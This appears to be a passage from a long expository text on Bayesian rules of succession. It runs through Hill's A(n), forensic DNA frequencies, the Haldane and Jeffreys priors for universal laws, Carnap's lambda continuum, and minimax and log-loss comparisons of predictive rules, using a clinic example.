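All three rules set the eleventh patient's probability of recovery equal to the observed frequency, but ten recoveries in a row are about three times as probable under the urn as under a constant probability of 0.7. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) analyse this difference in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*. With exchangeable events, the probability that the next two are both successes is the variance of θ plus the square of its mean, which for the urn is 0.019 + 0.49. The probabilities of longer runs depend on higher moments of θ. If we know only that the mean is 0.7, the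 probability of two recoveries could be anything from 0.49 to 0.7.

They conclude that the martingale condition does not, by itself, determine predictions for several events ahead. They are right, but this is less of a problem for someone who has stated a complete rule. The urn rule gives a prediction after every possible continuation, so we can multiply the predictions to get the probability of any sequence.

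*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* describes giving up exchangeability as assuming that the process changes over time, though in a restricted way. If the predictions form a martingale, the observations become approximately exchangeable far enough into the future. That may be acceptable to someone with a huge data set and a rule that is easy to compute, but less so to a doctor with ten patients who has to predict the eleventh. *TabMGP* relaxes the conditions further, requiring only that the predictions converge. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) also studies rules that aren't martingales. With such a rule, the probability for the next event can differ from the long-run frequency the person expects, although the difference shrinks for events further ahead.

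### Hill's rule for measurements

Suppose the clinic also records how long its seven successful patients took to recover: 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 days. The Bayesian bootstrap predicts that the next recovery will take one of these times, with probability 1/7 each. It therefore gives a recovery time of ten days probability zero, which is unreasonable.

Bruce Hill's model avoids this by making the next measurement equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between the earlier ones, counting the two open ends as gaps. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, calls it A(n), where n is the number of measurements so far. The clinic's seven recovery times make eight gaps, so each has probability 1/8. The probability that the next recovery takes less than ten days is between 4/8 and 5/8, depending on how much of the probability in the gap from 9 to 12 days we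 assign to times below ten. The observed frequency, 4/7, lies between these limits. Although all seven patients recovered within 20 days, the next one takes longer with probability 1/8, so an unbroken run doesn't lead to certainty.

Before we see any recovery times, exchangeability alone gives the eighth a probability of 1/8 of being the longest, if there are no ties. A(7) is the further assumption that this probability is still 1/8 after we have seen the first seven, whatever they are. Hill defends it with an example in which we know the weights of all but one of 100,000 emperor penguins. The heaviest weighs 1,000 pounds and the others weigh less than 100. Since one such giant exists, there may well be another, so it doesn't seem unreasonable to give the missing penguin a probability of 1/100,000, rather than zero, of weighing more than 1,000 pounds.

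Hill had proved in 1968 that if A(n) holds at one sample size, it holds at every smaller one. Anyone who takes A(99,999) to hold exactly in the penguin example must therefore accept A(1), under which the second penguin is as likely to be heavier than the first as lighter, whatever the first one weighs. Hardly anyone would agree if the first weighed 1,000 pounds. Hill's explanation is that A(99,999) is only approximately right, and that small departures from it can build up into large ones as the sample size is reduced to 1.

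Hill proved that no proper, countably additive prior can exactly satisfy A(n) when there are no ties, and a short argument shows why for A(1). For any value m, let t be the probability that the first measurement exceeds m. Under A(1), the probability that the first exceeds m and the second is higher still is t/2. By exchangeability, the probability that the second exceeds m and the first is higher still is also t/2. These two cases cover every way both can exceed m, so both exceed m with probability t. But t is also the probability that the first exceeds m, so whenever the first does, the second must too.

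The two measurements are therefore certain to be on the same side of any value we name, much as the doctor who copied every frequency was certain that the first two patients would have the same outcome. With countable additivity, this would hold for all fractions at once, so the measurements would have to be equal, which contradicts our assumption of no ties. Finite additivity doesn't let us combine the fractions this way, so A(n) can be coherent at every sample size, as Lane and Sudderth showed. Hill reports that Peter Lenk later obtained A(n) as a limit of proper priors.

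A(n) doesn't apply directly to patients who either recover or don't, because such records consist entirely of ties. In the clinic's record, seven patients tie at 1 and three at 0. Hill has a separate version for ties, called H(n). (Polson and Zantedeschi use the name A(n) for the rule (a+½)/(N+1), which isn't Hill's definition.)

### Database frequencies in court

Forensic scientists often have to turn a frequency into a probability. Suppose a stain at a crime scene has a DNA profile that 50 of the 10,000 people in a database share. An expert may tell the court that an unrelated person would have this profile with probability 0.005.

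Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science*, defend this practice but insist that the frequency summarizes data and the probability is the expert's degree of belief. They justify the practice by exchangeability, which is enough when we know the frequency in the whole population and the person is one of its members, as with the clinic's first ten patients. If the expert knows that the culprit belongs to a smaller group with a different frequency, the argument has to start from that group instead.

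A database, however, is a sample, and Taroni and colleagues point out that the profile's frequency in it only estimates the frequency in the population. The person who left the stain may not be in the database, so the expert is in the same position as the doctor with the eleventh patient. To get from the sample to that person, Taroni and colleagues give θ a beta distribution whose two constants are the number of people in the database with the profile and the number without it. The mean of this distribution equals the database frequency.

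They call this distribution a prior, but its constants come from the database. Pólya's urn produces the same distribution after 50 matches in 10,000, so the expert must not update it on that database again. A second update would leave the mean at 0.005 but shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4.

With 50 matches in 10,000, the observed frequency is 0.005 and Laplace's rule gives 0.0051, so the choice hardly matters. With one match, the observed frequency is 1 in 10,000 and Laplace's rule gives about 2 in 10,000. Forensic scientists often express the strength of a match as the probability of a match if the suspect left the stain, divided by its probability if someone else did. The first probability is close to one, so using the observed frequency instead of Laplace's rule roughly halves the second and doubles the reported strength. If nobody in the database has the profile,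 the observed frequency is zero and the ratio is infinite. The beta distribution is also undefined, because one of its constants is zero.

One fix is to count the person who left the stain, since that person has the profile. If the expert regards them as exchangeable with the people in the database, the observed frequency becomes 1/10,001, which is then used as the probability that a different person has the profile.

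We can go further with urns that leave room for types nobody has seen. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* reviews several, which statisticians developed for problems such as sampling species. The urn contains a special ball, and whenever we draw it we add a ball of an entirely new colour. In a version with two constants, w and d, suppose we have seen n individuals of k different types. The next individual belongs to a type we have already seen n_i times with probability

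(n_i − d)/(n + w),

and to a new type with probability (w + kd)/(n + w). Here d is at least 0 and less than 1, and w is greater than −d. The discount d takes a little probability from every type we have seen and reserves it for types we haven't.

For the stain, n is 10,001 and the profile's count is one. With w = 1,000 and d = 0, the probability that another person has the profile is 1/11,001. With w = 0 and d = ½, it is 1/20,002, which makes the match twice as strong as simply counting the stain does. The expert has to choose w and d, just as someone using Carnap's rules has to choose λ. A large share of profiles that occur only once in the database favours a larger discount, for the reason Good gave with the naturalist's species.

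## Should an unbroken run make a universal law probable?

A universal generalization is the statement that every event of some kind, seen or unseen, has the same outcome, such as "all ravens are black" or "everyone who gets this treatment recovers". It therefore rules out new outcomes, whereas the forensic expert in the last section set aside some probability for DNA profiles that nobody had seen yet. One exception refutes such a law, so only an unbroken run can support it. Unbroken runs are also where the rules for predicting the next event disagree most. After ten recoveries in ten patients, the straight rule gives the next recovery a probability of 1, while Laplace's rule gives it 11/12. The two rules disagree far more about whether every future patient will recover.

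### Broad's result

Suppose the clinic will eventually treat M patients. Laplace's uniform prior makes every total number of recoveries equally likely, so all M patients recover with probability 1/(M+1), and the first N all recover with probability 1/(N+1). Dividing one by the other gives the probability that all M recover, given that the first N did:

(N+1)/(M+1).

(Zabell prints a 2 instead of the 1 in the denominator in one passage, but the derivation earlier in the same paper gives M+1.)

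After ten recoveries in ten, the probability that the first 21 patients all recover is 11/22, or one half. For the first 1,000 patients it is 11/1,001, or about 0.011, and it approaches zero as the number of patients grows. The doctor is therefore 92% sure that the next patient will recover, but practically certain that some patient eventually will not.

Under any rule in Carnap's continuum with a positive, finite λ, the probability of an exception right after N successes in a row is a constant divided by N+λ. These probabilities shrink as the run gets longer, but their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. An exception is therefore certain sooner or later, and a smaller λ only postpones it.

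The philosopher J. J. Fries raised the problem in 1842, and C. D. Broad drew attention to it in 1918. But Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who also worked on the foundations of statistics, credits Broad in *Theory of Probability* (1948) with the first clear recognition that the uniform prior doesn't match the way people generalize. Jeffreys gives the example of someone who has seen one in a thousand of England's "animals with feathers", all of them with beaks. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that all such animals have beaks is then about 1/1,000, which, Jeffreys wrote, "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

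We might reply that if a feathered animal without a beak existed, somebody would have seen it and we would have heard about it. Jeffreys answers that this argument relies on another generalization, that other people mean the same things by their words as we do, and Laplace's rule makes that generalization just as hard to accept.

### Accepting the result

One response, which Zabell calls "stonewalling", is to say that the intuition is wrong and the rule is right. Price and Laplace both gave this response. De Morgan put it most strongly in 1838, writing that no finite experience can give any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for all time. In 1847 he calculated that if 100 instances have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. He admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but thought it as rational as any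 other result of the theory.

This position has a long history of ridicule. Keynes mentions a German philosopher, Bobek, who calculated that after 5,000 years of sunrises, the probability of another 4,000 years without a failure is no more than 2/3. (The formula gives 0.56.)

De Morgan's arithmetic is correct, but the probability is low because of what the doctor assumed before treating anybody. A doctor who expects to see 1,000 patients starts by giving a probability of 1/1,001 to all of them recovering. Ten recoveries in ten multiply that by eleven, but the law remains improbable because the doctor began 99.9% sure that it was false. With an endless series of patients, the starting probability is zero, and no run of recoveries can raise it. Zabell therefore rejects the idea that a starting probability of zero is neutral, since it expresses certainty that the law will fail.

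The doctor's opinion has consequences that we can test in a few weeks, even if one defends the zero probability by pointing out that nobody could ever collect on a bet that an endless series has no exceptions. After ten recoveries in ten, a doctor who follows Laplace's rule would bet at even money that at least one of the next eleven patients will fail to recover. Anyone who finds that too pessimistic has already rejected the uniform prior.

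### Haldane's rule

The economist F. Y. Edgeworth wrote in 1922 that pure induction achieves nothing unless the generalization has some initial probability from another source. Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had been developing this idea in papers published in 1919, 1921 and 1923, partly in response to Broad. Their remedy was to give the law itself a positive probability before seeing any data. According to Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, the concept was theirs, but it was Haldane who in 1932 proposed a concrete prior that combines a lump of probability at one value of θ with a smooth density over the rest. (The improper Haldane prior appears in the same paper, but it is a different proposal.)

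To get Haldane's rule of succession, give the law that every event succeeds a probability of 1/2. If the law is false, treat all values of θ as equally likely. A run of N successes has probability 1 under the law and 1/(N+1) under the uniform prior, so after the run the odds on the law are N+1 to 1, and its probability is

(N+1)/(N+2).

This is the number that Laplace's rule gives for one more success, but here it is the probability that there will never be a failure. The next event succeeds for certain if the law is true, and with Laplace's probability if it is false:

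p(N,N) = (N+1)/(N+2) + [1/(N+2)] × [(N+1)/(N+2)] = 1 − 1/(N+2)².

After ten recoveries in ten, the next patient recovers with probability 143/144, compared with Laplace's 11/12. The two rules differ more for longer predictions:

| After 10 successes in 10 | Laplace | Haldane |
|---|---|---|
| The next event succeeds | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| The next 11 all succeed | 0.500 | 0.958 |
| The next 100 all succeed | 0.099 | 0.925 |
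| The next 990 all succeed | 0.011 | 0.918 |
| Every future event succeeds | 0 | 0.917 |

The second row is 11/12 + 1/12 × 1/2, or 23/24.

We can also find the probability of the law from the predictions alone, without using θ. Under Haldane's rule, the first event succeeds with probability 3/4, the second with probability 8/9 if the first succeeded, the third with probability 15/16 if the first two did, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the probability of an unbroken run. As the run gets longer, the product approaches 1/2, the probability we gave the law at the start. An endless run has a positive probability because the probability of an exception falls in proportion to 1/N² instead of 1/N. Haldane thought this a more reasonable estimate of how far we can trust an induction. Anyone who expects exceptions to become rare this quickly already gives the law some probability,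 even if they have not thought about it.

A single failure rules out the universal law, and from then on the predictions follow Laplace's rule. If the eleventh patient doesn't recover, the probability that the twelfth will drops from 0.993 to 11/13, or 0.846.

Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a long-run frequency of 1 differs slightly from a law, because a sequence can have some failures, or even infinitely many increasingly rare ones, while its frequency still approaches 1. The difference has no practical effect for someone who regards the events as exchangeable, because that person gives probability zero to a sequence with a long-run frequency of 1 and any failures.

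Haldane's own formula contains a slip. If L is the starting probability of the law, the probability of an exception after N successes is

(1−L)/[(N+2)(N×L+1)].

Haldane printed 1 instead of 1−L in the numerator. Wagenmakers and colleagues think this was probably a typographical error. To show that the printed formula must be wrong, they set L to 1. An exception is then impossible, but the formula still gives it a positive probability. With L = 1/2 and ten successes, the printed formula gives 1/72 instead of 1/144.

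### Jeffreys's finite version

In a 1933 reply, Jeffreys gave essentially the same rule for a finite population. He assigned probability 1/3 to every member having the property and 1/3 to none having it, and spread the remaining 1/3 over the totals in between. The first success rules out the case where no member has the property. The other two cases started with equal weight, as in Haldane's set-up, so after that success the odds on the law are 2 to 1, the same as Haldane's.

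*Theory of Probability* treats the general case, with probability k on each extreme. After N successes in N events from a population of M, the odds that all M succeed are

(N+1) × [(M−1)/(M−N)] × [k/(1−2k)].

If the population is much larger than the sample, the middle factor is close to 1 and the size of the population hardly matters. If there are 1,000 patients, all ten in the sample recovered, and k = 1/3, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the treatment will work for everyone. Under Laplace's prior, k is 1/(M+1), and the odds are 90 to 1 against it working for everyone.

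Jeffreys was unsure about the best k. He rejected 1/2 because it leaves nothing for mixed populations. With k = 1/4, a single success makes the law as likely as not, which he found "not unreasonable". But in a population of two, even Laplace's prior gives each extreme 1/3, so 1/4 is too low there, and a value that suits every population must lie between 1/3 and 1/2. He also considered a k that varies with M, found by dividing half the probability equally between the two extremes and spreading the other half evenly over all the totals, extremes included. For the 1,000 patients, this gives the law a probability of 0.85 after ten recoveries in ten.

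### Laws about several types

Carnap's critics often complained that his system gave laws a probability of zero, apparently without knowing of Haldane's paper. With three or more types of outcome, the zero comes from Johnson's sufficientness postulate. The postulate requires the probability that the clinic's next patient shows no change to be the same after ten full recoveries as after nine full recoveries and one partial improvement, because neither record includes a patient who showed no change. But only the first record is compatible with the law that everyone recovers fully. A doctor who takes that law seriously will think "no change" less likely after the first record, which the postulate forbids.

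In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka, Ilkka Niiniluoto and Theo Kuipers weakened the postulate by letting the prediction also depend on how many types have appeared so far. According to Mondadori, in *Hintikka's inductive logic*, Hintikka began by asking which general hypothesis about the whole universe is most probable given the sample, whereas Carnap had asked how probable each type is for the next individual.

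This change makes the prior a mixture, with part of the probability on hypotheses where only one type ever occurs, part on hypotheses where exactly two occur, and so on up to all of them. For the clinic's three types, suppose a doctor gives probability 1/3 to each of these numbers of types, treats the types alike, and considers all long-run frequencies equally likely within each hypothesis. After ten full recoveries, the doctor's probability that everyone will recover fully is 22/27, or 0.81. If the record is instead nine full recoveries and one partial improvement, that law is ruled out, but the doctor gives probability 2/3 to the weaker law that every patient will at least partly improve.

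The number of types also affects ordinary predictions. If six of ten patients recovered fully and the other four partly improved, this doctor gives a probability of 0.568 that the next patient will recover fully. If only some of those four partly improved and the rest didn't change, the probability is 0.538, because a third type is now certain to exist and gets a larger share of the probability.

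Zabell (1996), in *Confirming universal generalizations*, argues that laws have zero probability in Carnap's system as an immediate consequence of the postulate, not because of any deep fact. The smallest change that removes this consequence produces a new continuum, which differs from the old one only in that evidence can confirm laws. Johnson's proof can be extended to the new continuum with modest additions, so Carnap could have had such a system in 1952.

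The change can be small. Suppose the doctor divides half the probability equally among the three laws under which all patients have the same outcome, and spreads the other half evenly over all possible sets of long-run frequencies. After any mixed record, the predictions are still those of Johnson's first rule, (n_i+1)/(N+3). The postulate fails only for unbroken runs. After ten full recoveries in a row, the probability of another is 0.993, whereas the rule gives 11/13, or 0.846.

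### Where does the weight come from?

In all these systems, a law can become probable only because someone gave it a positive prior probability. One can fairly ask whether they had any reason to do so other than to get the desired answer. Zabell remarks that the Wrinch–Jeffreys priors look ad hoc, and that some people in 1919 may have thought these priors begged the question.

*Theory of Probability* states that "Any clearly stated law has a finite prior probability", where "finite" means greater than zero. Giving a law zero probability would rule it out for good before we had any evidence against it. This is a good reason to avoid zero, but it doesn't tell us what number to use instead. There are infinitely many clearly stated laws, and they can't all have the same positive probability if only one of them can be true. Jeffreys also discusses k largely by trying values and looking at the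 answers.

The number makes a large difference. With two outcomes and a uniform prior in case the law is false, we get:

| Starting probability of the law | Law, after 10 in 10 | Next success, after 10 in 10 | Law, after 1,000 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 0.917 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.918 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.925 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.963 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 (Haldane) | 0.92 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

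After ten successes, the law's probability depends mostly on its prior probability, L. If L is small, a run of roughly 1/L successes raises the law's probability to one half.

The probability of the law also depends on what we expect if it is false. Suppose a doctor gives the law even odds but thinks that a treatment that sometimes fails will still usually work, with a prior density proportional to θ². A long run of recoveries is then less surprising without the law, so it supports the law less. After ten recoveries in ten patients, the law has a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.92 under a uniform density, and the next recovery has a probability of 0.987, compared with 0.993. After such a run, greater initial optimism about imperfect treatments therefore makes the doctor slightly less confident that the next patient will recover.

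Sometimes knowledge of the subject supplies the weight. Etz and Wagenmakers describe Haldane's example of the plant *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. Two genes picked at random therefore lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12, and in that case half of the offspring of a suitable cross will show a new combination of the parents' traits. If the genes share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Haldane imagined 400 seedlings, of which 160 show new combinations. The probability that the true proportion is exactly 1/2 then falls from 0.917 to 0.028. Nobody could call the 11/12 ad hoc, because it comes from counting chromosomes. (The lump of probability sits at θ = 1/2 here, so the data can count heavily against it, but no single seedling can refute it.)

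The statistician Karl Pearson suggested a more general source, the past record of laws. Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that a process which solidified hydrogen once will work again, but scientists are far more confident than that. Pearson explained their confidence by counting kinds of event rather than single events. If every kind studied so far has followed a fixed routine, a new kind probably will too. Jeffreys similarly says that if half the cases examined so far have shown routines, the prior probability that a new case will show one should be 1/2. But he also sees that this can't serve as a foundation, because each earlier routine was itself a generalization from a finite number of observations, and someone who starts with Laplace's prior will never consider any of them established.

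Pearson's argument therefore can't persuade someone who gives every law zero probability, but it can help someone who already accepts some laws choose a starting probability for a new one. That probability should vary with the subject. All the pure substances that chemists have examined may have fixed freezing points, which would justify a high starting probability that another substance has one too. Medical treatments have no comparable record, so a law about a new treatment should start lower.

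Even a well-chosen weight relies on exchangeability. Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014, computers had verified it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. Under Haldane's rule, the probability that the conjecture is false would be less than one in a billion billion. But the checked numbers are the smallest ones, and a mathematician who thinks an exception might appear only among very large numbers doesn't regard the checked numbers as exchangeable with the rest.

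Patients are a better case for exchangeability, and the doctor's main problem is choosing the starting probability that the treatment always works. A doctor who starts at even odds would be 92% sure of this after ten recoveries, which is hard to believe of any treatment. If the doctor starts at one in a thousand, the same ten recoveries raise the probability to only about 1%, and the next patient's chance of recovery is almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives. But after 1,000 recoveries without a failure, this doctor would think it as likely as not that the treatment always works.

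## Which rule predicts best, and by what measure?

So far we have judged predictive rules mainly by the opinions they imply, and coherence alone has ruled out few of them. We can also compare rules by how far their predictions miss, but which rule does best depends on how we measure the miss.

### Squared error

Suppose each patient recovers with the same fixed probability θ, independently of the others, and we estimate θ from the record with a rule from Carnap's continuum,

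(a + λ/2)/(N + λ).

For a given θ, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the estimate and θ, averaged over all the records that could occur.

The count a has variance Nθ(1−θ), so the estimate has variance Nθ(1−θ)/(N+λ)². The estimate's average is (Nθ + λ/2)/(N+λ), which misses θ by λ(1/2−θ)/(N+λ). This miss is the bias. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

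[Nθ(1−θ) + λ²(1/2−θ)²] / (N+λ)².

Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the same formula for beta priors in general. A larger λ makes the estimate vary less from record to record but pulls it towards 1/2. With 25 patients, the errors are:

| | λ = 0 (straight rule) | λ = 2 (Laplace) | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0069 |
| θ = 0.3 | 0.0084 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.0040 | 0.0069 |
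| Average over all θ, equally weighted | 0.0067 | 0.0062 | 0.0069 |

Laplace's rule beats the straight rule when θ is between about 0.14 and 0.86. *Solving a coin-flip l2 mimimax estimation problem* proves that Laplace's rule also has the smallest average error among rules of any form when all values of θ count equally.

The error in the last column is the same for every θ. Since (1/2−θ)² = 1/4 − θ(1−θ), the numerator of the formula equals λ²/4 + (N−λ²)θ(1−θ). When λ = √N, the θ term is zero and the error is 1/[4(√N+1)²].

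This rule is also minimax, meaning that its largest error over all θ is as small as possible. Hoff's proof uses the beta prior with both constants equal to √N/2. The rule gives the average of θ under this prior after each record, so no other rule has a smaller error averaged over this prior. If another rule had a smaller largest error, its error would be smaller at every θ, and so would its average error, which is impossible.

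The guarantee becomes less attractive as N grows. With 10,000 patients, λ is 100, and the minimax rule beats the straight rule only if θ is between 0.43 and 0.57. Its error is 2% smaller than the straight rule's at θ = 0.5, but 2.7 times as large at θ = 0.1.

Someone who uses λ = √N at every sample size also contradicts their judgement that the order doesn't matter, which requires a constant λ. After one success, this person gives success-then-failure a probability of 0.75 × 0.207, or 0.155, and failure-then-success a probability of 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. They can avoid the contradiction by choosing one sample size in advance and keeping its λ throughout. But a doctor who plans for 10,000 patients must then be about 95% sure, before treating anyone, that the recovery rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, even though nothing about the treatment supports that opinion. Hoff calls this prior "least favorable"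 because it makes estimation hardest.

Which rule is minimax also depends on how we measure error. If we divide the squared error by θ(1−θ), an error of a given size counts about 25 times as much at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 0.5. The straight rule's expected error is then 1/N for every θ, and Hoff notes that it is now minimax.

Suppose instead we score the prediction against the next patient's outcome, counting a recovery as 1 and a failure as 0. A prediction p then has an expected squared error of θ(1−θ) + (p−θ)². At θ = 0.5 this is at least 0.25, whatever the prediction. Always predicting 1/2 gives an error of exactly 0.25 at every θ, so the minimax rule is now to ignore the data. Few people would accept that rule. The worst-case error is large only because a fair coin is hard to predict, and we shouldn't penalize a rule for error that no prediction could avoid.

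### Carnap's search for the best λ

Carnap used expected squared error in 1952 to compare the rules in his continuum. Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, sets out the calculation. Carnap imagined a complete description of a universe and averaged the squared errors over all samples of a given size and over all the types. For two types and a universe much larger than the sample, this gives the formula above. Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best λ for a given θ:

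λ = θ(1−θ)/(1/2−θ)².

The sample size has cancelled. The best λ is 0.56 if θ is 0.1 and 5.25 if θ is 0.3 or 0.7, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 1/2. It is zero only if θ is exactly 0 or 1. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, gives Carnap's example of ten observations with θ = 0.3, where the straight rule has an error of 0.0210 and the best λ has an error of 0.0138. (French prints 0.01236, but the formula gives 0.0138.)

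Carnap was criticizing statisticians' preference for unbiased estimates. The straight rule is the only unbiased rule in the continuum, and he showed that it is never the best one unless the universe is perfectly uniform. According to French, Carnap also found that we can improve on the straight rule without knowing θ, because knowing that at least two individuals differ is enough to specify a positive λ with a smaller expected error.

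If the clinic will treat 1,000 patients who don't all have the same outcome, the most uniform possibility is a single exception, for which the best λ is about 0.004. For any more mixed population the best λ is larger, and the error falls steadily as λ rises from zero to its best value, so 0.004 gives a smaller error than zero in every case. But after seven recoveries in ten, using 0.004 instead of zero changes the prediction only from 0.7 to 0.69992. Carnap was right that being unbiased doesn't make an estimate best, but this guaranteed improvement is too small to matter to a doctor.

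To find a λ that makes a real difference, we need to know roughly what θ is, which is what we are trying to estimate. One response is to estimate λ from the record too, and Holm proposes a rule for this that builds on one in Kuipers (1986), *Some estimates of the optimum inductive method*. The simplest form of Holm's rule puts the observed frequency in place of θ in the formula for λ. After seven recoveries in ten, λ is 5.25 and the next patient recovers with probability 0.631. After ten in ten, λ is 0 and the next recovery is certain, as under the straight rule. Holm thinks such certainty is usually absurd after one observation, so he adds a factor that slows the adjustment.

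Holm argues that if we wait long enough before adjusting λ, we will predict better than with any fixed λ that is at least some chosen distance from the best one. But how long we must wait depends on that distance, which we don't know. Adjusting λ also makes the probability of a sequence depend on the order of its outcomes. After seven recoveries in ten, the simplest version gives recovery-then-failure a probability of 0.2092 and failure-then-recovery 0.2080.

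Someone can learn about λ without this inconsistency by assigning probabilities to its possible values, as Good recommended. Holm proves that updating these probabilities is equivalent to using one ordinary prior, and concludes that this only moves the problem of choosing a prior. Holm is right, but the equivalence is also why the predictions stay coherent. *Optimum Inductive Methods* (1993) argues that background knowledge and the aim of the inquiry should restrict the choice of prior, which seems more promising than looking for a λ that suits every subject.

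### The logarithmic score

Squared error penalises certain but wrong forecasts only mildly. If the eleventh patient fails to recover after ten recoveries, the squared error is 1 for the straight rule and 0.84 for Laplace's rule. The logarithmic score penalises such forecasts much more heavily. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and infinite for a probability of zero. The straight rule therefore incurs an infinite loss when an unbroken run ends.

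Logarithms turn products into sums, so a rule's total loss over a record is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record. The rule's regret is this total minus the loss from announcing the best fixed probability every time. That probability, known only in hindsight, is the final observed frequency, f = a/N. Because regret is a difference, it isn't high merely because the coin is hard to predict.

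Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/1320 to any particular sequence of ten patients in which seven recover. Forecasting a 0.7 chance of recovery every time gives the same sequence a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1/450. This is 2.94 times as large, so the regret of Laplace's rule is log 2.94, or 1.08.

We can find a limit on the regret for every record in the same way. Laplace's rule gives any particular record with a successes in N events the probability 1/[(N+1) × C(N,a)], where C(N,a) is the number of ways to arrange the successes. The best fixed probability gives it f^a (1−f)^(N−a). Dividing the larger by the smaller gives

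(N+1) × C(N,a) f^a (1−f)^(N−a).

Everything after N+1 is the probability of exactly a heads in N tosses of a coin with bias f, so it can't be more than 1. The regret of Laplace's rule is therefore at most

log(N+1).

The regret reaches this limit only on unbroken runs. For 1,000 events the limit is 6.9, or about 0.007 per event.

The Russian information theorists Krichevsky and Trofimov studied a rule with a better guarantee in 1981:

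p(a,N) = (a + 1/2)/(N + 1).

This is the rule in Carnap's continuum with λ = 1. *Universal RoShamBo Machine via Universal Probability* (Ryu, 2025) derives it from the beta prior with both constants equal to 1/2. Its regret is at most ½ log N + 0.7. According to *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021), the smallest worst-case regret any rule can achieve also grows like ½ log N, so another rule could improve only the constant.

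| Record | Regret of Laplace's rule | Regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 7 in 10 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| 10 in 10 | 2.40 | 1.74 |
| 500 in 1,000 | 3.23 | 3.68 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 3.32 | 3.68 |
| 1,000 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.03 |

Laplace's rule predicts better on most of these records, and in long sequences it does so whenever the frequency is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule predicts better at frequencies near 0 and 1, where Laplace's rule does worst.

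*Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) notes that the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is close to optimal only for long sequences. When the number of events is known, the exact optimum gives each record a probability proportional to the highest probability it could have under any fixed chance of the event. The regret is then the same for every record. For ten events it is 1.54, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's worst-case regret is 1.74.

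This optimum depends on when the sequence ends, a defect it shares with the squared-error minimax rule. For two events, it gives the probabilities in the opening section's table, including 0.4 for two successes. For three events, it gives a probability of 0.397 that the first two are successes. Someone who doesn't know how many events there will be can't tell which probability to use.

### Why the guarantees need no exchangeability

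The proof of the log(N+1) limit uses only arithmetic on a single record, so it doesn't assume that the events are independent, that θ exists, or that anyone regards the events as exchangeable. The limit would hold even if an opponent chose each outcome after hearing the forecast. *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2013) explains that this is useful for compressing data because a good rule for assigning probabilities gives a short code, even if no random process produced the file. For a file of 1,000 zeros and ones, a code that uses Laplace's rule is at most about ten bits longer than one that uses the file's actual frequency of ones throughout.

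But the guarantee compares the rule only with fixed probabilities, all of which may predict badly. Suppose 1,000 events strictly alternate between success and failure. The best fixed probability is 1/2, with a total loss of 693. Laplace's rule has a total loss of 696, so its regret is small even though it ignores an obvious pattern. Small regret therefore can't justify ignoring the order. Ryu describes a forecaster who counts events that follow a success separately from those that follow a failure, and applies the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule to each group. This forecaster's loss on the alternating sequence is only about 8. If the order carries no information, however, the separate counts roughly double the worst-case regret with no benefit.

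### Can a good score make an opinion rational?

We might hope to choose among coherent opinions by asking which one should expect the best score. But every coherent person expects their own predictions to do best. If someone's probability for recovery is p and they announce x, they expect a squared error of

p(1−x)² + (1−p)x² = p(1−p) + (x−p)²,

which is smallest when x = p. The logarithmic score has the same property. So the optimistic doctor and the doctor who follows Laplace's rule each expect to outperform the other.

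The philosopher David Lewis thought a test of this kind could still pick out one λ. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he argued that we can't fully trust a method that rates a rival as more accurate than itself. Using Carnap's measure, he calculated that only one λ passes this test on any given evidence. After an unbroken run, or with no evidence, that λ is 0. Lewis considered this choice unreasonable and preferred to give up the measure.

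With no evidence and a universe of M individuals, Lewis's equation implies that someone who uses λ should recommend (M−1)λ/(M+λ) instead. The change can be small. If M is 1,000 and λ is 2, the recommended value is 1.994, and anyone following such advice would get down to zero only by doing so repeatedly. *Lewis on immodest inductive models* replied that Lewis had set up the equations wrongly. Holm reports that Lewis later attributed the disagreement to an approximation in Carnap's measure, and that Paul Horwich claimed in 1982 to have proved, without the approximation, that every method passes the test.

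Worst-case guarantees don't depend on anyone's opinion about θ, but they can't show that one coherent rule is better than another in every case. Under any such rule, the probabilities of all possible records of a given length add up to one, so a rule that gives one record a higher probability than its rival does must give another record a lower one. Haldane's rule, for instance, gives half the probability to the law that every event succeeds. On a run of 1,000 successes its loss is at most 0.69, compared with 6.91 for Laplace's rule, but on every record with a failure its loss is 0.69 greater than Laplace's.

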